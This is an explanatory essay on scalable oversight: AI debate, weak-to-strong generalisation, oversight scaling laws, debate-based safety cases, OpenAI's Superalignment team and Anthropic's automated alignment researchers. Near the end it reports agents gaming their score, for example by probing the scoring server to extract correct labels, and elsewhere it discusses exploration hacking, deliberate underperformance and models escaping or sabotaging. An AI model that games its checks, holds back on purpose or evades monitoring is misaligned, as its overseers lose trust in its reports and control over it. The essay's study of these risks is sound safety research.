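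*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One AI wrote the change, and a second AI, the critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The critic challenges one step, a call to a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The person judging the debate then only has to look up the version number.

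A complete discussion would branch into thousands of objections and replies. A debate follows a single path through them, but that path is informative because each side steers it towards the other's weakest point. Similarly, a beginner can tell which of two Go masters is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

Irving and his co-authors support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

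- If H has to answer alone, it can settle only the problems in the class P.
- If one AI proposes an answer x and H checks it, they can settle the problems in NP. These include large sudokus, which are hard to fill in but easy to check.
- If a second AI may then object with a statement y, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x that survives every y?"

Each further turn puts another "there is" or "for every" in front of H. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This follows from a standard theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating chain of "there is" and "for every". One debater takes the "there is" steps and the other takes the "for every" steps.

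Suppose the question is how many primes there are below one million. The answer is 78,498, but Alice, one of the debaters, claims 78,500. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures must be false. Her opponent, Bob, points to a false one, and Alice splits that half again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add up pairs of figures and test that one number.

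This works only if Bob knows which half is false, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can. Real AI systems have limits, so although the theorem shows that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck, it doesn't show that real debaters would end up honest.

The first experiment was equally idealised. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the pixels shown to the judge were always accurate, and most arguments contain no evidence that reliable.

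### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a way to win debates dishonestly, which had emerged in experiments. A debater makes an argument that contains a mistake neither side can locate.

In the clearest case, which again involves primes, Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but no known method finds factors this large in reasonable time. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. Bob knows this but can't tell which one, so he has to guess, and then guess again when she divides the range he picked into ten more. After five rounds, he has one chance in 100,000 of having picked the correct range every time.

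The judge has no good option, because ruling for Alice would reward her for lying, and ruling against every argument with parts that nobody can refute would punish honest debaters too.

One way out is *doubly-efficient* debate, so called because it works for debaters and judges with limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument. For the code change, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of debate's appeal.

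The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues still follows a single path, but Bob no longer has to find the mistake. He only needs a reasonable degree of uncertainty about where it is.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns more if his estimate is close to her answer.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims that would settle it.
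3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. If these probabilities don't fit his earlier estimate, Alice can earn points by predicting whether that estimate was too high or too low. Bob loses whatever she gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the end, a person judges the last claim directly, and Alice earns points if she said correctly in which direction Bob was wrong.

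Bob says that exactly one of the claims about the ten ranges is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This fits his estimate that the number is certainly not prime. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she can't expect to gain by disputing the 90%. Suppose she picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and then learns the truth. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and once in ten she loses 0.9, which averages to zero. Saying that 90% is too high does no better.

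The protocol makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a sound argument, because Bob can cast a little doubt on each of its parts. Her argument withstands this attack only if it is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to cancel the majority, so a 25% error rate per study is enough to overturn the conclusion every time, and ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong at once, the proof fails every time, so ρ is 100.

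Stability also determines how much training the method needs. If Bob guessed at random among ten subclaims for five rounds, he would find a flaw about once in 100,000 debates. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ⁵ debates before training gets a useful signal, which is about 1,000 if ρ is 4.

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every part of it. Second, if Alice is dishonest, there is a Bob who wins on average and needs only moderately more computation than she does, even when her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers when the arguments for them are unstable, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

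The theorem is a real advance, but developers can't use it directly as a training method. The bound on Bob's extra computation contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. Three of the present authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and fixed it with a new definition of stability. For mathematical subclaims, where stability is least likely, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest machine-checked proofs instead.

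### Tests with weaker judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. Judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which summarises experiments with both human and AI judges.

Such comparisons probably overstate the benefit of debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that forcing consultants to defend answers they would not choose makes consultancy artificially weak. In many of the successful experiments, the debaters could also quote from a text that the judge could not see. Debate then helps by showing the judge evidence from the text, and the benefit shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

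Their own experiment removes both advantages. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. The judge sees the whole problem, and automatic checks determine whether the solution is actually right. The table shows the gain over consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

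| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

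With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because the model learns to produce more solutions like those the judges approve.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections rather than check them. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings cannot establish a general rule. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In theory, debate is supposed to work beyond human level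 mainly because of its later rounds, so these tests barely examine that mechanism. The tests also used models that had not been trained to debate, which might matter a great deal.

The need for a judge who checks objections is worrying for the transition beyond human level, because a critic that is qualitatively more capable than people could raise a valid objection that no person can check.

Human judges have done fairly well so far. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, using specialist questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Developers who want to save money by using AI judges instead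 of humans therefore have to test each one separately.

Instead of debating, two AIs can work through their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did worse for two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. The weakest judge most resembles a person supervising a superintelligence. But an agreement between two AIs is useful only if they are not colluding against the judge, and debate at least gives each AI a reason to expose the other.

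### Several small steps or one large one

None of these experiments covers a chain of successors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model one by treating supervision as a contest between a Guard and a more capable Houdini that tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. With ratings G and H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

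A Guard 400 points behind wins once in eleven games.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models against each other in four games, using every pairing. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. The paper then measured how fast each side's rating in a game rises with the model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers.

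They used these trends to calculate how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points more capable, with the best choice of intermediate steps. The success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's higher figure is misleading, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

The case for small steps follows from the formula. Suppose Guards and Houdinis improve equally fast with general ability, and a Guard has an advantage of A points over an equally capable Houdini. If developers cross a total gap of D points in n equal steps, each Guard faces a Houdini that is D/n points more capable, so its advantage is A − D/n. The overall chance is again the single-step chance raised to the power n.

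If D is 1,200 and A is 1,000, the Guard is 200 points behind in a single step and succeeds 24% of the time. With two steps, it is 400 points ahead in each, and the overall chance of success is 83%. Seven steps give the best chance, 94%. With 20 steps the chance falls to 91%, because each extra step is another opportunity to fail.

Splitting the gap into smaller steps lowers the chance of success if the Guard has no built-in advantage. With A at zero and a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 9% of the time in one step, 6% in two and 2% in four. A developer who wants to proceed gradually therefore needs a form of supervision that favours the overseer. Debate looked promising here because judges improved with general ability while debaters became no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than defenders, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The working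 backdoors did not get harder to spot.

Under this calculation, developers may be able to make a step safer by making it smaller, whereas the induction in the previous section gave every step the same reliability. But the calculation also assumes that a Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard as soon as its own Guard has beaten it, and catching a misaligned system does not make it aligned. Engels and colleagues also caution that errors at different steps may depend on each other, and that they prompted their models to deceive rather than training them to.

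### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on both AI-assisted supervision and gradual progress. One of its core assumptions is that AI capability will not stop at the human level, which AI has already passed on some clearly defined tasks. Safety methods designed around human abilities would stop working beyond that level, so the plan is to use new AI capabilities for safety as they become available.

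Another assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that capability grows without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, developers can discover the flaws in a safety method on one system before they build a far more capable one. Progress could still be fast, because AI may speed up research. According to the plan, people will have to make decisions quickly and will need efficient ways to check safety research done by AI.

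The company calls methods that use AI to help people judge AI, such as debate, amplified oversight. Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular step, would then guide how the company uses AI internally to speed up safety research.

Much of this is still an aim for systems above human level. The company is developing amplified oversight so that people can keep supervising systems that surpass them, but the experiments to date are far from showing that it will work. Continuous progress wouldn't guarantee success either, because in the model by Engels and his co-authors, small steps help only if the overseer starts with an advantage. The sharp left turn that Soares expects would also break the assumption of continuity when the plan most depends on it.

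### A safety case that rests on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to show to argue that its AI is safe. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They trained the AI through debate and keep training it that way while they use it. The developers' argument that the AI will not sabotage the research has four premises.

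The argument starts by assuming that training has worked, so that neither debater could do much better with a different strategy. Developers can see when training stops producing gains, but this might happen because a model is holding back. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main danger, and they leave the space for evidence blank. They don't know how to get robust guarantees against it and consider this a major gap. OpenAI has since concluded that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming on purpose, which makes the gap look wider.

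Next, a system that plays the debate game well must give correct answers nearly all the time. To support this, Buhl and her co-authors compare the real debate with an imaginary, exhaustive one that follows every branch and asks a judge about each. The developer has to show that the two debates give nearly the same results, and that the exhaustive debate's results are true. Prover-estimator debate now supplies much of the proof that the results nearly match, but only for stable arguments, and the sketch gives no evidence that real research questions have such arguments.

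Debate can produce false results if the human judges share serious biases, and Buhl and her co-authors expect good human input to be among the hardest things to get. Debate may also fail when a researcher's judgement comes from long experience and is hard to defend step by step.

The system must also stay as accurate in use as it was in training. This is the best supported premise, because the developers use debate to evaluate every action and keep retraining the model on the results. They mainly have to show that they have set this up properly and retrain often enough.

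Finally, the remaining errors must not be able to cause serious harm. The sketch assumes that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. If the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, the run is safe if Z is much larger than ten. The finished paper also has to pass a series of separate debates. But an average error rate of 1% over 100 such runs would still allow one run in which every action is bad, so developers would need a limit for each run as well as an overall rate. Buhl and her co-authors work out this premise only for sabotaged research, and leave malicious code and escape from the data centre to similar arguments.

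They conclude that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. Safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while the AI versions mostly justify a system after it is built. That is a serious limitation if training itself is dangerous, and OpenAI has since proposed safety cases for training runs.

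Even a complete version of the argument would cover only low-stakes uses, where it takes many bad actions to do serious damage. If a single action could be catastrophic, the last premise is false, and retraining comes too late to keep the error rate down. Buhl and her co-authors accept that this is probably the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope to apply the argument first to early AI systems that do alignment research under tight restrictions, and to use that research to prepare for the systems the argument cannot cover.

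## OpenAI's Superalignment programme, 2023–2024

By July 2023, OpenAI's official plan was to use early AI systems to do alignment research. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that does alignment research itself, from idea to experiment. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems, step by step, up to superintelligence. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over those four years.

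To align the first automated researcher, the team needed a training signal for work that people find hard to judge. It planned to give human judges AI assistance, and to study how models trained on tasks people can judge behave on tasks they can't. It would then check the model's alignment with automated searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also stress-test the process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Without this test, passing the checks would be weak evidence that a model was aligned, because misaligned models might pass too.

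OpenAI set a demanding standard for success, requiring the team to convince other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem. But in the announcement, OpenAI did not name any result that would make the company stop building more capable models.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's main experiment dealt with the training signal. Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superhuman AI, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the person's place and a larger one in the place of the superhuman AI. They used models from the GPT-4 family that had not yet had any assistant training, spanning a ten-million-fold range in training compute. For each task, they did the following:

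1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained the same large model on correct answers instead, to find its ceiling.

The student usually ends up somewhere between the supervisor and the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far it gets:

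PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

In a side experiment, an old image classifier identified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A stronger vision model scored 64.2% after training on the old classifier's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the old classifier's score and its own best score, a PGR of about 42%. Another student scored only 60.7% with the old classifier's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 58%, because it scored only 63.7% with correct ones. PGR measures a student's improvement relative to its own best score, so a student with a high PGR may still be poor at the task.

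The student may not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes, because a large model has already learned a great deal from text, often including how to do the task. The labels may only have to show it which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to distinguish code that does what the user asked from code that doesn't. Even a supervisor who is often wrong might get it to report the difference.

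Students did beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, though the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even for wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Intermediate models: clear gains, especially for larger students |
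| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the answers without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own answers. In plain training, the student's target is the supervisor's label w, a probability between 0 and 1. The confidence loss changes the target to (1 − α)w + αs, where s is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 early in training. At that value, if the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student's answer rounds to 1 (true), the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training favours the student's answer.

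On the language tasks, this brought a GPT-4 model supervised by a model at about GPT-2's level close to GPT-3.5's performance. It also made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But it works by favouring the student's judgement over the supervisor's, which is dangerous if the student might be scheming. Burns and colleagues assume that models are not scheming at this early stage of training.

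The poor results on predicting preferences are the most worrying, because reward models are trained to predict preferences. The team hoped to elicit a superhuman reward model and use it to align other systems. Burns and colleagues left open why students did so much worse on preferences than on language questions. They concluded that today's training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

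The researchers also tried using a series of increasingly capable models, with each labelling examples for the next. This helped in chess, made little difference on the language tasks and did not improve reward modelling.

Even a PGR of 80% can leave many mistakes. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 95%, the student is right 88% of the time, so it makes more than twice as many mistakes as it would at the ceiling. With a real superhuman system, developers often could not calculate the PGR, because they would not have the correct answers needed to measure the ceiling.

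### Two differences from the real case

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment may be too easy. One is that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they might learn to give the answer a human supervisor would give, even when they could give a more accurate one. In the experiment, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, perhaps because one model's mistakes are hard for another to predict.

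*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports a test in which the supervisor's answer was added to each question, making it easy for the strong model to copy. Performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, since developers would not normally put the supervisor's answer in the question, but a superhuman model may be able to work out that answer.

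Another test compared equally accurate sets of labels. The student did much better than its labels when their mistakes were random, but barely better when it could easily predict the mistakes. People's mistakes are often predictable, so human supervision may be closer to the second case.

The other difference is that language models train on human text, which probably contains questions much like the ones in the experiment, so the students had already trained on examples of people using the ability that the labels were supposed to elicit. A superhuman ability would not appear in human text. A model might acquire it through reinforcement learning, and it might be harder to elicit.

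The photograph experiment partly addresses this, because its student models had learned from unlabelled images and still recovered around half the gap. But people can recognise what is in those photographs, so the result is weak evidence about knowledge that no person has.

### What later studies found

Later work supports the basic effect and clarifies when it fails. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This could be useful because developers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. However, the basic theorem assumes that the student can represent the right answer, which would be hard to confirm for a superhuman task.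 *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and to overtraining the student on the supervisor's labels.

Pre-training, the initial training on text, appears essential. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of versions of two families of language models, saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions could not outdo their supervisors, and the ability emerged as pre-training went on. This supports the idea that weak labels bring out what a model has already learned from text. It also makes the second difference more worrying, because the result gives no assurance about abilities that come from elsewhere.

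Successive models may also share blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that, across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. But they also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend holds, each generation will learn less from the one before, and supervisors will miss more of the faults they share with their students.

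Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors on problems unlike those in its training. Their remedy learns which of several supervisors to trust, and it beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar tasks. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that a strong student will behave well where its supervisor can check and worse where it can't, and reports that this problem grows as the capability gap between them widens.

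*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested two approaches related to weak-to-strong training. One trains a model on easy questions in the hope that it will also be truthful on hard ones. The other uses no human labels and looks for what the model treats as true. No method was reliable on data with realistic complications. When the task was to judge whether statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead, probably because that feature was more prominent to the model. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has the right answers, developers might not notice such a failure until it caused a disaster.

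### Whether people can judge the research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, published his own version of the plan in 2024 in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He doubts that the first automated researchers will be merely human-level, because AI ability is uneven. By the time AI matches human researchers in its weakest areas, it will be well ahead of them in others, perhaps programming and mathematics. He therefore wants developers to align "somewhat-superhuman" systems first, using a mixture of methods. If they are confident they can trust these systems, they would have millions of copies work out how to align superintelligence.

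Aschenbrenner expects AI-assisted supervision to help a lot when AIs produce more work than humans can check. He is less hopeful about it when AIs understand things their overseers don't, as if an AI had invented quantum physics and its overseers knew only Newtonian physics. In those cases he relies more on models generalising well from tasks humans can supervise to tasks they can't, for which the evidence so far is mixed. He also wants defences in case alignment fails, such as isolated data centres, monitoring by less capable but trusted models, and removing dangerous biology from the training data. He would avoid reinforcement learning on long tasks for as long as possible, because it could teach a model to lie or seek power.

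A standard objection to both versions is that an AI able to do alignment research is already dangerous. It has to understand how developers train and test AI systems and where those methods fail, and a scheming AI would need the same knowledge to evade them. Developers would then have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely ask an AI for help with it.

Burns and colleagues accept part of this. They expect the first such system to be qualitatively superhuman in some important ways. They also assume that moderately superhuman systems will be enough to solve the problem and will be around long enough to finish the work. They don't claim that either assumption is true by default.

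Leike answers the objection by arguing that evaluating research is easier than producing it, so people would not need to match the AI's research ability if they could recognise good work. Aschenbrenner similarly says that a paper might take him months or years to write, but that he can judge somebody else's within a couple of hours. He adds that fraud may take longer to catch, and that GPT-3 could not reliably detect misbehaviour by GPT-4.

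The reply is right about many kinds of research, but even when judging the work is easier than doing it, it may still take too long. If a paper takes five hours to judge, fifty reviewers working 40-hour weeks can judge 400 papers a week. Millions of automated researchers could produce far more than that. AI reviewers could help, but the developer would have to trust them too.

Reviewers can check an AI's claim that a new method raises PGR by rerunning the experiment. But if the AI argues that the method will also work on a system nobody has built, they may have only its argument to judge, and researchers studying debate found that an argument can contain a flaw that neither side can locate. Leike's reply is therefore strongest for experiments with a clear score, the kind of work on which Anthropic would test AI agents in 2026, and weakest for the decision to trust a much more capable successor.

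### The end of the team

Aschenbrenner thought developers should be willing to give a large fraction of their computing power to automated alignment research once AI progress sped up. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI had failed to keep its own promise even before then. About six unnamed people familiar with the team's work told him that the team never received close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, and one said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

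The promise was vague from the start. One source said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first, with most of the rest in the final year.

The 20% pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Genewein and colleagues use trends in hardware investment and computation per dollar that multiply to 3.75-fold growth in computing power a year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 5% of the total after one year and 1.4% after two. But the plan would have needed the most computing power at the end, to run the automated researchers.

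The team lost its main protector in November 2023. Sutskever, an OpenAI board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. After Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work, and he formally left in May 2024. Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Five said the shortage of computing power got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the beginning.

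Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasised testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. Fortune reported that Burns and two more of the paper's twelve authors had also left by August.

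OpenAI did not comment on Kahn's article, and his sources were anonymous, but Leike's public statement supports their main claim. The team never had the promised resources, so the episode doesn't settle whether the technical plan could have worked. But it shows that promising a percentage of computing power means little without a schedule, an agreed way to measure it, and somebody with the power to enforce it. Enforcement matters more as the plan advances, because the computing power that alignment research needs could also go to building and selling more capable models.

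The Superalignment team's four-year programme would have ended in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's current target date for an automated AI researcher. In its policy proposals of late 2026, the company turned to capability thresholds and safety cases.

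## Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

Jan Leike's idea of an automated alignment researcher outlasted his team at OpenAI. Nearly two years after resigning, he co-authored a study at Anthropic in which AI agents carried out a small alignment project from idea to result. Two of his co-authors helped write a larger study in August 2026.

The strategy is to use current models for alignment research, so that safety work speeds up along with everything else. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps people build more capable AI. In the other, AI that is safe to use helps people handle more capable AI safely. If only the first loop speeds up, a small number of human researchers will have less and less time to align each successive model.

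Carlsmith also thinks an automated researcher is a better first target than superintelligence. An AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the researcher first and use it to help build the superintelligence. They could keep reviewing its work, without giving AI systems full responsibility for safety.

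### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had their agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a problem that Leike's old team had worked on. The agents tried to raise performance gap recovered (PGR), a score that equals 1 when the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels. Both models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas.

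The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI's student models had done worst on this task, recovering only about 10% of the gap with plain training. Two Anthropic researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. The workspaces contained no correct labels. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

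One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. Suppose the strong model, before any training, gives answer A an 80% chance of being the better one, but the teacher picks B. The method estimates, without using any correct labels, that the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

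The strong model trains on this 73% instead of the teacher's label. The method then updates its estimates using the trained model's predictions and repeats the process.

Agents made much more progress when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that look inside the model or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance made agents do worse, because when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they could no longer run a quick, small test before committing to a large one.

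The score of 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on those test examples. They also had far more working time than the two researchers. A fairer test is how well the methods work on new problems.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. That method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

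The researchers also tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system, the closest they came to a real use. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The method depends on the strong model having clear opinions of its own, and Sonnet 4's were too weak on this data. In the example above, if the strong model starts at 50% instead of 80%, the formula gives A a 40% chance, which only restates how often the teacher is wrong. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's opinion was too crude, and they tried only one idea.

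### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up.

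None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, which they could do because everyone knew what a legitimate solution looked like.

Better methods might one day help people keep smarter-than-human AI aligned. But Anthropic says the experiment's result is "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists, since the company chose a problem with an unusually clear measure of success.

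Anthropic sees a possible route from this problem to harder ones. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many fields, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. The methods found so far haven't transferred reliably.

The company also suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for agents' poor sense of which ideas are promising. People would then spend less time coming up with ideas and more time designing good tests. Judging by METR's evaluations, agents are not yet much help with designing tests.

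### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from a stand-in problem to actual bad behaviour. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure and, for each one, a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

Four AI agents surveyed the research on the failure. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each idea, an agent described the method in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

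The score was "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance from the untrained model's result to a perfect one that the method covers:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

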